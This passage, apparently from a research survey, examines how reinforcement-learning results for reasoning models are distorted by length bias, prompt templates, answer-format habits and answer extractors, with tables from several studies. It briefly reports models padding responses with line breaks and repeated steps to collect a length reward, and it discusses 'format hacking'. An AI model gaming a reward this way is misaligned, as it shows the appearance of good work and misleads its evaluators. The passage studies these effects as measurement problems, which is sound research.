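Giving every token the same weight also has drawbacks. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that averaging over all tokens can make training unstable in its later stages when a batch contains many long wrong responses. Its developers prefer to average within each complete rollout first, which brings back division by length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's updates are less biased but vary more.

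The best way to weight tokens may also depend on the model. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, found that equal token weights worked better for the base version of Qwen3-8B. For the version already trained to follow instructions, GRPO's averaging did better on most datasets and settings. Recipes from 2026 use both methods, so recent results may still be affected by the bias.

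### Rewarding length directly

Some developers reward length on purpose. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models on format and length without an answer key. They let $x$ be a response's length as a share of the maximum, chose a target share $p$, and defined the length reward as

$$R = \begin{cases} 1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2, & 0 \le x \le p,\\[2ex] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2, & p < x \le 1. \end{cases}$$

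The reward rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at the target length, then falls to −1 at the maximum length. Only a response in the right format can receive a positive total reward.

Targets $p$ from 0.4 to 0.8 led to similar accuracy, but the extremes failed. With $p = 1$ there is no penalty for long responses, and their length quickly approached the context limit, where the software cut them off. With $p = 0.1$, responses shrank throughout training, and performance declined after an early spike. Xin and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of exploration.

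The low target had this effect even though its penalty looks mild. A response three times as long as the target still gets about 0.9 of a possible 1. Once every rollout for a question has the right format, only length changes the reward, and dividing by the standard deviation inflates these small differences just as it does small format bonuses.

Xin and colleagues also reproduced an earlier reward that adds the length share $x$ to the correctness reward. By step 54, 52.9% of responses reached the limit, and accuracy fell sharply. This formula gives a full point to a response that fills the context without reaching an answer, about as much as it gives a correct answer of a few words.

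A model can also earn a length reward by padding its response. In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to answer questions about charts in a set sequence of steps. To encourage enough reasoning, they rewarded responses of 150 to 400 tokens. In some runs, the models added line breaks or repeated the same step to reach that length. This usually happened early, and training could collapse permanently because the padded responses still earned the length reward.

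Sinha and colleagues responded with a stepped reward intended to make the models lengthen their reasoning gradually. It gave 0.5 for responses of at least 100 tokens and 1.0 for those above 150. The steps alone do not reduce the reward for padding, so they also gave zero reward to any response with more than five line breaks in a row. That check would miss padding that repeats a step in ordinary words. They give no figures for how well either measure worked.

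A reward can favor length even when nobody intends it to. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of rewarding models on mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. They write that using GPT-5 as the judge produced outputs 30% longer than rewards based partly on fixed rules. Their averages for Qwen3-8B imply a larger difference of 48%, with an average length of 1,462 under the GPT-5 judge and 986 under their partly rule-based system.

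### When longer reasoning helps

Some growth in length accompanies better answers. In the later stages of Xin and colleagues' main run, responses grew by 14.0% while average accuracy improved by 10.5%. Words associated with checking and reconsidering also became more common, especially on hard problems. But the reward favored longer responses during these stages, so the run does not show that the model needed all the extra text. When only correctness was rewarded, the same model's responses became shorter.

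*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) found a similar association across six training methods. On new problems, the method with the largest gain, 4.2 percentage points, made responses 1.6 times as long. The two methods that shortened responses lowered accuracy. But the methods differ in much more than length, so this is only a correlation.

Nohara and colleagues controlled for more of these differences. They trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with penalties of varying strength on long responses, keeping the rest of the setup the same. Accuracy usually rose with length up to a point, then leveled off or fell. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens, but only 19.5% without a penalty, when its responses exceeded 12,000 tokens. The run without a penalty used DAPO's averaging, so GRPO's length divisor cannot explain the extra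 length. On the harder 2025 AIME, however, accuracy was still rising at the greatest lengths tested, from 13.3% to 21.5% for the same model.

Even where accuracy fell, the most common answer among many samples was more often correct when responses were longer, although individual answers had become more scattered. If the share of correct samples on a problem falls from 90% to 60%, the most common answer is still correct, but a single attempt is four times as likely to be wrong. Long reasoning may therefore be more useful to a user who samples many answers and takes the most common one than to a user who samples only one.

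In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for unnecessary length in responses to questions that a model could already solve. Questions with only correct rollouts contribute nothing to the update, but responses to them grew anyway, on training and test problems. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more frequent on easy and hard questions alike, which suggests that habits learned on hard questions had spread to easy ones. Wu and colleagues used GRPO's averaging, so its length bias may have contributed. The bias was probably not the only cause, because fine-tuning on examples, which involves no advantages, also lengthened the responses.

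Their remedy truncates a response only if all the responses sampled for the question are correct and that response is more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average. The truncated response normally loses its final answer and therefore its reward. In a group of 32, a single failure gets an advantage of about −5.6, so the penalty is strong even though the method affects only about 0.5% of responses.

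On the 2024 AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 30.0% to 43.1% while its average response shrank from 15,498 to 3,342 tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning also improves accuracy, so comparing the recipe with DAPO on a 7-billion-parameter model is a fairer test. The model reached 57.6% with 9,983 tokens under DAPO and 62.6% with 4,903 under Wu and colleagues' recipe. The recipe includes other changes to training, so the cuts may not explain the whole gain. Cutting too much text also reduced accuracy. A 32-billion-parameter model fell from 72.4% to 65.3% when training capped responses at about 4,000 tokens, but scored 73.2% with a cap of about 8,000.

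The right length therefore depends on the question as well as the model. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) adjusts the length reward for each question during training. It sorts the rollouts by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. The reward then favors whichever half was more accurate, and ignores length if there is no clear difference. With only eight rollouts, each half contains four, so one lucky guess could determine which half the reward favors.

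## Experiments that vary the prompt template

Whether a base model appears able to do mathematics can depend on the prompt template. Before training anything, Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5-Math models on five mathematics benchmarks with four kinds of prompt. The first is the R1 template, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The second is the Qwen template, which puts the question inside the special markers of Qwen's chat format and adds an instruction to reason step by step and box the answer. The third is a few-shot prompt with four worked examples before the question, and the fourth is the question alone. The table gives average accuracy in percent across the five benchmarks, and accuracy on one of them, MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

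| Prompt | 7B, average | 7B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average | 1.5B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 21.2 |
| Four worked examples | 23.8 | 61.6 | 19.7 | 50.4 |
| Qwen template | 26.5 | 50.6 | 24.2 | 33.0 |
| No template | 38.2 | 69.0 | 33.1 | 61.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model had the same weights in every row, so its score of zero is weak evidence of what it can do. It may have continued the text instead of answering, run past the 3,000-token limit, or put its answers where the grader did not look, and the accuracies alone do not show which.

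Liu and colleagues suspect that pretraining is the cause. Qwen's developers included question-and-answer pairs from chat models in the pretraining data for Qwen2.5-Math. If they joined each question and its answer into one continuous text, the model would have learned to follow a question directly with a solution, and any template would be unfamiliar. In a separate test, the Qwen2.5 models answered all 500 questions without a template, while Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than without one.

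This remains a hypothesis because it is based on the models' behavior, not on their pretraining data. Liu and colleagues also gave a Llama model extra pretraining on joined pairs, and reinforcement learning then worked much better. But extra pretraining on ordinary mathematical text helped too, so the result does not isolate the effect of joining the pairs.

Other models do better with a template. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) used the Qwen template for models that supported chat markers, but gave Llama-3.1-8B the R1 template because its pretraining had not included such markers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that models did best with a mathematics prompt in their own chat template and worse with no template, and noted that instruction-tuned models depend heavily on the expected format. However, *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical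 Areas* (2026) found that adding the chat template lowered accuracy for all six models tested on a sample of 200 problems. Each prompt in that test also contained a worked example, which may have partly substituted for the template.

### How a poor starting prompt enlarges a gain

Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the R1 template, the Qwen template and no template. They repeated each run on four question sets, which ranged from 57,000 varied problems to 2,000 exercises in basic arithmetic. With a suitable question set, the model reached an average accuracy of about 40% in all three cases.

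The apparent gain therefore depends mostly on the model's accuracy before training. Training raised accuracy by about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen template and 7 with no template. The 32-point figure alone greatly overstates what the model learned, because removing the template from the untrained model would have produced most of that gain.

Liu and colleagues argue that a mismatched template destroys the model's ability and that reinforcement learning then reconstructs it. "Destroys" overstates the damage, which disappears when the template is removed. Still, the runs suggest that the model had to relearn more than a layout. A few thousand easy questions should be enough to learn where tags go, yet with the R1 template, training on the narrower question sets leveled off at a lower accuracy. With the Qwen template, training on GSM8K gave the best result and nearly doubled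 accuracy, even though its questions are much easier than the test problems. Liu and colleagues conclude that when the template suits the model reasonably well, training mainly reinforces reasoning that the model already has.

A better baseline is the highest score the untrained model reaches with any ordinary prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar argument, having compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official releases and standardized evaluations. If training has improved a model's reasoning, they write, the model should at least beat its untrained version when that version is given a few worked examples in the prompt, which require no training. The answer extractor can also cause a low starting score. Lyu measured how much of the reported gains came from the extractor by re-scoring stored outputs.

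### Filler text as a prompt

Even a prompt padded with meaningless text can raise a model's baseline score. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied rewards that have little to do with correctness. In a post on the same project, the team also tried a "spurious prompt", which combines the question with placeholder text from a LaTeX package. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 with this prompt than with Qwen's default prompt. The spurious prompt also produced a higher score than two other common prompts.

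When Liu and colleagues removed the Qwen template, the same model gained 18.4 points on MATH-500. The similar figures suggest that the filler may help mainly by replacing a prompt that suits the model badly, although the two experiments may differ in other ways. The team also says they "found" the filler prompt, so they may have tried others that did worse, in which case some of its lead could be luck.

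Adding the short, relevant instruction "Let's solve this using Python" had an effect of similar size, raising accuracy by 15.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 24.2 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Chen and colleagues also warn that prompt formatting can substantially shift the baseline of Qwen's mathematics models. The surrounding text matters during training too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens, and a model's accuracy still rose when the mathematics instruction stayed in the prompt.

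### Asking a trained model for another format

Most evaluations ask for the same answer format that training rewarded, so they would miss a model that can no longer use any other format. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) tested for this in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, one to give answers after four hash marks and the other to give them in a box. For each copy, the prompt and the reward program both required that copy's format, and the rest of the training setup was the same.

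They then asked each copy to answer all 1,319 test problems in each format, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The table shows how often a model answered in the requested format, whether or not the answer was correct, when that format differed from the one it was trained on.

| Run | Trained on boxes, asked for hash marks | Trained on hash marks, asked for a box |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.45% | 99.77% |
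| Seed 83 | 60.12% | 99.62% |
| Seed 84 | 25.63% | 99.77% |
| Seed 85 | 97.95% | 99.55% |
| Seed 86 | 59.51% | 99.62% |
| Seed 87 | 21.08% | 99.92% |

In four of the five runs, training on boxes reduced the model's compliance with a request for hash marks by 35 to 74 points. Almost every response that left out the hash marks contained a box instead. Compliance in those four runs also fell with two paraphrases of the request, so the effect does not depend on one wording. The run with seed 85 improved under all three wordings, and nothing in its setup explains why.

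Training the model to use hash marks did not comparably harm its ability to box answers on request. The model already boxed answers almost perfectly when asked before training, and Chang and colleagues think the effect of training depends on how familiar the format is to the model. Training on boxes may have reinforced this habit, leading the model to box answers even when prompts asked for another format.

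It is less clear how the reward reinforced the box. This model boxed nearly all its answers from the start, so the format should usually have canceled out of the advantage. One possible source of pressure is the reward program, which required an exact match inside the box and credited 44 fewer of the original model's boxed responses than the evaluation program did. Training could therefore have favored a particular way of writing the answer inside the box, though Chang and colleagues do not test this.

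The loss matters most when software depends on the requested format. In the run with seed 83, the box-trained model scored 92.3% with a strict reader when the prompt asked for a box, but 56.4% when it asked for hash marks. The original model scored 77.7% on the hash-mark prompt, so by this measure training made it worse at the task. To compare readers, Chang and colleagues add each model's lead over the other in its own format. Across the five pairs, this sum averaged 42.7 points with the strict reader and −0.2 with Math-Verify, a tool that searches the whole response. The box-trained models could still solve the problems, but they often reported the answer in the wrong place.

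### Where the preference comes from

Chang and colleagues used a smaller model, SmolLM2, to check whether the format requirement itself causes the preference. The same sum, applied to how often each copy used the requested format, was 64.1 points when the reward required the format and −6.5 when it required only a correct answer. The comparison used one seed, and the model rarely followed either request at the start, so the result applies to how a model acquires a preference rather than how it loses an ability.

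Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model use one answer format almost exclusively. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the same 7,377 worked solutions, changing only the marker before the final answer. The training prompts contained no instruction about format. When they later asked the copy trained on hash marks to box its answers, none of its 2,000 responses contained a correct boxed answer under the strict reader. The copy trained on boxes did almost as badly when asked for hash marks, and the result held for three seeds. Both copies' accuracy under a lenient reader also fell, from about 70% to 55%.

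Training a model to use one format does not always make it worse at using another. Chang and colleagues trained one version of OLMo-2, an open model from a different family, to answer in JSON and another to answer in XML, two common formats for structured data. Before training, the model followed requests for each format more than 97% of the time, and neither version became worse at the format it had not trained on. Both the model and the formats differed from the earlier experiment, so it is unclear which difference explains the result.

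### A marker that changed the answer

Training on hash marks caused a different problem, which appeared when Chang and colleagues tested the GSM8K-trained models on MATH-500. GSM8K answers are almost always plain whole numbers, while MATH-500 answers can also be negative numbers, fractions or algebraic expressions. In the run with seed 83, the hash-trained model used the hash marks in 99.4% of responses when asked to, but it tended to put plain digits after them whatever the answer was. In one response, the model worked out −50, boxed it and then wrote 50 after the hash marks. In another, it boxed the complex number $6+9i$ and wrote 69 after the hash marks.

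This failure is barely visible in the overall score, because the number of correct answers after the hash marks only fell from 265 to 259 out of 500. The number rose from 178 to 246 on problems whose answer was zero or a positive whole number, because the model used the hash marks more consistently, but fell from 87 to 13 on all the other problems. The model had learned both to use the hash marks and to follow them with the kind of answer that usually comes after them in GSM8K.

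Accuracy on these hash-mark requests was also lower when scored with Math-Verify, by 6.8 to 11.0 points across three seeds. When the same models answered in a box, their accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original. A general loss of mathematical ability would have lowered both scores, so the drop comes mainly from how the models respond to a request for hash marks.

To check whether such scores reflect the models' intended answers, two annotators judged 625 responses without knowing which model wrote each one. For the hash-trained models on MATH-500, scores from the strict reader rose by an average of 8.5 points, while the human judgments implied a loss of 6.6 to 9.7 points. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the human estimate ran from −33.4 to +6.3. This interval supports the conclusion that the strict reader overstated the gain, but not that the models became less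 accurate.

### When the reward ignores the requested format

Including both formats in the training prompts does not prevent the problem if the reward does not check them. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of tasks in which GSM8K questions required the answer after four hash marks and questions from the harder MATH dataset required it in a box. In three of their runs, the reward came entirely from a reward model that scored the response as a whole. All three models boxed every answer and scored 0.00% on GSM8K, down from 31.99% before training. Their scores on MATH rose from 19.8% to between 35.8% and 72.6%.

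The base model solves most of a set of competition problems, so it can do school arithmetic, and its score of zero on GSM8K measures only the format. When Feng and colleagues instead used a rule that checked the numerical answer, the same model reached 95.3%.

They call the failure "format hacking", which suggests that the models exploited the reward. A simpler explanation is that the reward did not distinguish requested formats from unrequested ones, so the models could settle on one format without losing reward. With Llama-3.1-8B, the same three reward models also reduced GSM8K accuracy from 60.5% to between 1.2% and 16.2%, but these figures do not show how much of the drop came from format.

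### Training on several templates

Lu and colleagues' PrAg-PO, which trains on mixed templates with separate format rewards, is a natural remedy. It picks a template at random for each question. All eight rollouts for the question share that template, so each advantage is relative to responses to the same instructions. Some templates require reasoning and answer tags, others allow free-form working, and some require a separate section that checks the solution. Lu and colleagues trained two models on 13 templates from existing projects. For a third, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, they expanded the set to 35 with a commercial language model.

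They tested every model with only its default template, which should favor methods that train on a single one. Mixed templates nevertheless gave the highest accuracy, in percent of all test questions:

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Mixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.5 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.1 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

The method's lead over DAPO is modest for two of the three models. For each run, Lu and colleagues report the checkpoint that scored best on the test benchmarks. This may favor their method, because its runs lasted longer before collapsing and so offered more checkpoints to choose from. The longer training is still useful in itself. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model also delayed collapse, but left accuracy much lower.

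The trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B model was about equally accurate with several different templates. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that no single "gold" prompt in the mixture produced the gain. The result also suggests that the model had come to depend less on the wording around the question, but they do not report the same test for a model trained on one template.

In their mixture, the correctness reward always uses the boxed answer, whatever the layout around it, so these experiments do not test whether mixed training would prevent the failure that Chang and colleagues found. A direct test would train a model on a mix of boxes, hash marks and other answer markers, reward each marker only when the prompt requests it, and then request a marker that the model had not seen in training.

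Research on ordinary fine-tuning offers some support for training on varied templates. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that training on more templates improved both accuracy and robustness to new wordings, with diminishing returns. A bad template could still do harm, and one small Llama model did better with two templates than with three. Attempts to pick the best template in advance did not generalize, and choosing templates at random gave the most stable results.

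### Small mismatches in the template software

The template fault in Open R1, which kept DeepSeek's small models from ever earning the format reward, could be fixed with a few lines of code. The code, which came out of a discussion that lewtun started, adds the missing think tag back to each response before the format check. Removing the tag from the template would have caused another problem, because without it the models usually reverted to the format of the instruction-tuned model they came from. The project eventually let users supply their own template.

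According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), even a missing line break or an extra space between the training template and the released product's template can also significantly degrade a model. Laguna's developers therefore rebuild the conversation with the product's template after every generation step during training and check that the text exactly matches what the model saw.

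## Re-scoring stored outputs with a second answer extractor

An evaluator who has kept a model's responses can score them again with a different answer extractor. The responses are the same both times, so any change in the score comes from the extractor. Lyu used this method on released models' gains on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, to separate the part due to better answers from the part due to where the models write them. Researchers often take such gains after mathematical training as a sign that reasoning skills transfer.

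### One gain, two readings

The physics question that one model answered in plain text and the other in a box comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Lyu gave 500 of these questions to Qwen2.5-7B and to the model that Zeng and colleagues trained from it in SimpleRL-Zoo. With an extractor that reads only boxed answers, the measured gain in accuracy from training was 30.6 points. Lyu's extractor also accepts answers in running text, for example after "the answer is", and applies the same rules to both models. With this extractor, the gain on the same responses was 9.8 points.

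Lyu calls the first figure the reported gain, $g_{\text{rep}}$, and the second the fixed-extractor gain, $g_{\text{fix}}$. The difference between them is the format gain:

$$D = g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}.$$

Here $D = 30.6 - 9.8 = 20.8$ points, and the format share is $D$ divided by the reported gain, or 68%. To pool several comparisons, Lyu divides the sum of the format gains by the sum of the reported gains, so that a comparison with almost no gain cannot distort the result.

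Even the 9.8-point gain is probably too high. Lyu's extractor counts a response as wrong when it finds no explicit answer, which happened in 56 of the base model's 500 responses but only 7 of the trained model's. Many of the 56 did contain an answer, usually an option copied out in full on its own line. An extractor published by Qwen's developers found the correct letter in 43 of them. With that extractor, the gain is 1.0 point, which would make the format share 97%. Training therefore seems to have improved the answers very little on this benchmark.

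### The pooled result

Lyu tested seven pairs of base and trained models, and four showed clear gains measurable with the fixed extractor. These four pairs use three 7-billion-parameter base models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Mistral. The models answered questions from ARC-Challenge, MMLU (a broad collection of exam questions), and MMLU's harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question under two prompts, only one of which asked for a boxed answer.

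Lyu then scored the responses with extractors copied from public evaluation and training code. The main result covers 46 comparisons, each using one pair, one benchmark, one prompt and one public extractor. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor. Format gain therefore made up 82% of the total, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%. The interval reflects only the choice of questions, and would be wider if it also allowed for differences between models.

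Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules could have produced the result. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without seeing the answer key or knowing which model had written each one, and a third settled their disagreements. The format share was 77% by their readings. When the extractor had found a letter, the readers found the same one 98.6% of the time. When it had found none, the readers found a correct answer in 52% of the trained models' responses and 39% of the base models', so the extractor had slightly underrated the trained models. The sample is too small to show whether the readers' 77% differs from the extractor's 82%, and no person has checked the readings.

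The format gain arises because training moved answers into boxes. Among multiple-choice responses whose answer the fixed extractor could read, a box appeared in 26.6% of those from the base models and 58.3% of those from the trained models. Responses cut off at the token limit do not explain this difference, which was larger on questions where neither model reached the limit (34.7% and 81.9%).

On mathematics problems with free-form answers, the base and trained models both boxed about 96% of their answers, and extractors that read only boxes showed almost no format gain. The base models therefore already used boxes in mathematics, the subject that training rewarded, and training seems to have extended the habit to questions they had mostly answered in plain text. Chang and colleagues' box-trained models behaved similarly. When a prompt asked for hash marks, their strict scores fell while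 their lenient scores held up.

### Five extractors, one set of responses

Gains on identical responses can differ even in sign. For the 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the extractors gave these results:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain after training, in points |
|---|---|---|
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Box first, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
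| Lyu's fixed extractor | Box or explicit statement in the text | +9.8 |
| MATH evaluation code | Last box only | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box only | +30.6 |

Lyu repeated this comparison for all 112 combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt. The largest and smallest gains on the same responses differed by a median of 15 points.

Part of that spread comes from using an extractor with the wrong prompt. OpenAI's simple-evals looks for an "Answer:" line because its own prompt includes an instruction to write one, but Lyu's prompts have no such instruction. In 14 of 25 comparisons outside mathematics, simple-evals gave the trained model exactly 0%. Without the two simple-evals extractors, one for multiple choice and one for mathematics, the median spread falls to about 10 points, which is still larger than many of the improvements that papers on reasoning models report.

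### How far the 82% extends

The result depends on Lyu's choice of prompts and of which extractor to use on each benchmark. The public extractors that look for a boxed answer first were mostly written for mathematics, and their developers do not use them on most of these multiple-choice tests. These extractors account for almost all of the gain behind the 82%. The format share is 85% and 83% for the two that read only boxes, and 56% for Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, which also picks up letters in the text.

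The share is 86% under the plain prompt and 79% under the prompt that asks for a box, because the base model boxes more of its answers when asked to, so a box-only extractor misses fewer of them. A pilot test with a different system message gave only 31% for one pair on MMLU, where the two main prompts gave 86% and 88%. The fixed extractor could find no answer in 45% of the base model's pilot responses, so much of what training added was a habit of finishing with an answer. Lyu's formula counts that habit as a gain in answers, and users would probably welcome it, but it is hardly evidence of better reasoning.

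Lyu also did not reproduce any published evaluation, so the 82% does not estimate how much of a published gain comes from format. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SimpleRL-Zoo reports that MMLU accuracy rose from 38.0% to 56.6%. On Lyu's responses to the prompt that asked for a boxed answer, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 57.4% with the fixed extractor. The two scores after training differ by less than one point, but the base model's scores differ by more than 15. The published evaluation may have missed some of the base model's answers, but it also sampled at a higher temperature, which makes token choice more random and can hurt a base model more than a trained one. Only responses generated under the original prompt and settings could separate these explanations.

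The same problem could affect many other releases. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases and found 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside the training domain. At least 13 of the 17 relied on programs that extract answers from generated text.

The result was very different for a larger model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained with DAPO, whose format share was 2.1% (interval −18.5% to 19.9%). Before generating these responses, Lyu had declared that a share below 40% would limit the main result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. When the prompt asked for a box, the base model already used one in 99.2% of its responses, which left training little to add. When the prompt did not ask for one, the trained model used a box in only 14.8% of its responses. This pair also differs from the others in its training recipe, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to size alone. The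 2.1% figure also depends heavily on a second step in Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, which searches the text for a letter. Lyu included that step, as the extractor's developers do, and omitting it raises the share to 43.6%.

The fixed extractor can also give misleading scores. In a small pilot with a Llama model, training moved answers to places the extractor doesn't search, and the measured score fell by 19 points. Among the responses where the extractor found an answer, the trained model was slightly more accurate than the base model, at 75.5% against 73.8%. Lyu excluded such cases from the pooled figure by requiring that the extractor find an answer in at least half of each model's responses and that the two models' extraction rates differ by no more than 20 points.

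### Why composition is not cause

Re-scoring can show what a gain consists of at the end of training, but not why training produced it. A model may box more answers because the reward required boxes, because boxed solutions in its rollouts happened to be better, or because of some other part of the training recipe, and the stored responses look the same in each case. Even if formatting accounts for a large share of the gain, the model may have learned other things that a test in another subject might not measure.

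*MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on a 7-billion-parameter model, states that in the first reinforcement learning steps the base model mainly learned to suit the answer extraction function, for example by putting answers to mathematics problems in a box. The report does not give the number of points this added. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 32.9% on the 2024 AIME and only 37.4% on MATH-500, a far easier test. A model that solves a third of AIME problems should solve most of MATH-500, so the low score is probably largely due to answers the extractor failed to read. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 56.4% on the AIME and 93.6% on MATH-500. The AIME gain is likely the better guide to how much the model's mathematics improved.

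Xiaomi first taught the model the format with a light round of fine-tuning on examples. This model started higher than the one trained directly from the base, but it fell behind after about 500 steps of reinforcement learning and finished lower. A much heavier round of fine-tuning gave the best final results, with 68.2% on the AIME, so the experiment does not show that teaching format early is harmful in general. The results do show that fine-tuning that teaches the format changes how the model learns afterward, so developers cannot add the early format gain in advance without affecting later training.

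### Baselines that were too low

Most papers release neither responses nor model weights, so critics can only compare published numbers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu did this for seven widely shared papers, including three that reward a model for its own confidence, in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). In most of the seven, the reported score before training was well below the score in Qwen's official release or in a standardized evaluation. In several, even the trained model scored below the properly measured base model. The suspected causes include answer format, parsing, sampling temperature and limits on response length, so the comparison covers more than format gain.

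Their first case is *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao and colleagues started from 49.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The standardized evaluation in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* puts the same model at 64.3%. Shao and colleagues report gains of 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones, which makes it possible to work out what the higher baseline would leave:

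| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Correct | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |

The correction lowers both gains by 14.9 points, so correct rewards still lead by 7.7 points. But the gain from random rewards falls from 74% to 46% of the gain from correct rewards. The claim that random rewards nearly match correct ones depends heavily on the low starting point. The gain from random rewards would be only 1.8 points if the starting point were 69.0%, which is Liu and colleagues' score for this model without a template.

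A second case is a paper on training with a single example. According to *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of the audit, the paper reported that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. The audit objects that the temperature was unsuitable and that settings differed before and after training. Liu and colleagues measured 61.8% for the same base model without a template. With that baseline, the gain falls from 37.6 points to 11.8, which is still substantial for one training example.

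*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* is the case closest to Lyu's. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, the paper's base model scored poorly on GSM8K because it did not follow the answer format the evaluation required. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer, the base model scored higher than the trained model had.

All these corrections take the trained model's score from one evaluation and the base model's from another, and the second evaluation might have raised the trained model's score too. If it added 15 points to both, the original gain would be unchanged. Some of the official figures also come from prompts with worked examples, while the papers used none, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not entirely fair. The audit gives good reason to distrust the size of the reported gains, but measuring them properly requires running both models under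 the same conditions. This would be possible if researchers published weights and individual responses, as Chandak and colleagues request.

The Spurious Rewards team addressed baselines in a later post, agreeing that sensitivity to prompts makes scores from different papers hard to compare and reporting that its own results held across several prompts. This makes it less likely that a single unlucky prompt produced the effect. It is a weaker answer to the auditors' main objection, that better prompting could deliver much of the gain, because the team's own filler prompt helped the untrained model almost as much as training with random rewards did.

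### When a second attempt only repairs the format

The same confusion can arise without any training. Developers often ask a model to review its answer and correct any mistakes, and they count a higher score afterward as self-correction. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, tested this on Qwen and Gemma models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. They separated questions where the extractor could read both answers from questions where it could read only one. The total change in accuracy is then an exact sum of three parts:

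$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} + \Delta_{\text{lost}}.$$

The first part covers questions with two readable answers. The second counts correct answers that became readable only after the review, and the third subtracts correct answers that became unreadable.

A 9-billion-parameter model gained 14.5 points on MMLU from reviewing its answers. Of these, 13.8 came from answers that the extractor could not parse the first time, and 0.7 from changes between parseable answers. Format repair can also hide losses from changed answers. A 2-billion-parameter model's MMLU score rose 8.0 points, even though its changes to parseable answers lowered the score by 2.3 points.

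The prompt could affect whether review seemed to help or harm. In an early version of the experiment, the models sometimes copied a placeholder from the instructions instead of filling in their answer, and when asked to review their work, they often started over and ran out of tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model seemed to lose 6.8 points on GSM8K by reviewing its work in that version, but it gained 1.0 point with clearer prompts and more tokens.

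An answer that became readable after review might also have changed in content, so the three-way sum is not enough to determine whether review improved the answers or only their format. Chen and colleagues kept the reasoning the models had written before and after review, and forced the models to add a final answer in a form the extractor could always read. This should remove any gain due only to format repair and leave the gain due to content. On MMLU, the 9-billion-parameter model's gain fell from 14.5 to 5.3 points.

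Chen and colleagues report that this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total and the content part, across eight combinations of model and task where at least 8% of first answers were unreadable. Only six combinations in their results meet that threshold, and the median of those six is 71%. The remaining 29% may contain real corrections, but it may also come from the forced ending, which gives the model another small chance to decide on an answer.

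Some self-correction was genuine. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 3.0 points from changes between readable answers. Two much larger models, one with 550 billion parameters, scored 8 to 27.5 points higher after review, but changes between readable answers contributed exactly zero points in all five tests. However, the extractor failed to read 22% to 49% of their first answers, perhaps because long reasoning used up the token limit, so these tests provide little evidence about how such models revise their work when they have room to finish.

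## Experiments that replace the correctness reward with format, random or wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times from the same starting point, with a different reward each time, to find out how much the model learned from feedback on its answers. Re-scoring finished outputs cannot show this. Their paper, published in June 2025 and revised in February 2026, reported the random-reward gain whose baseline Chandak and colleagues dispute.

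### Five rewards in one recipe

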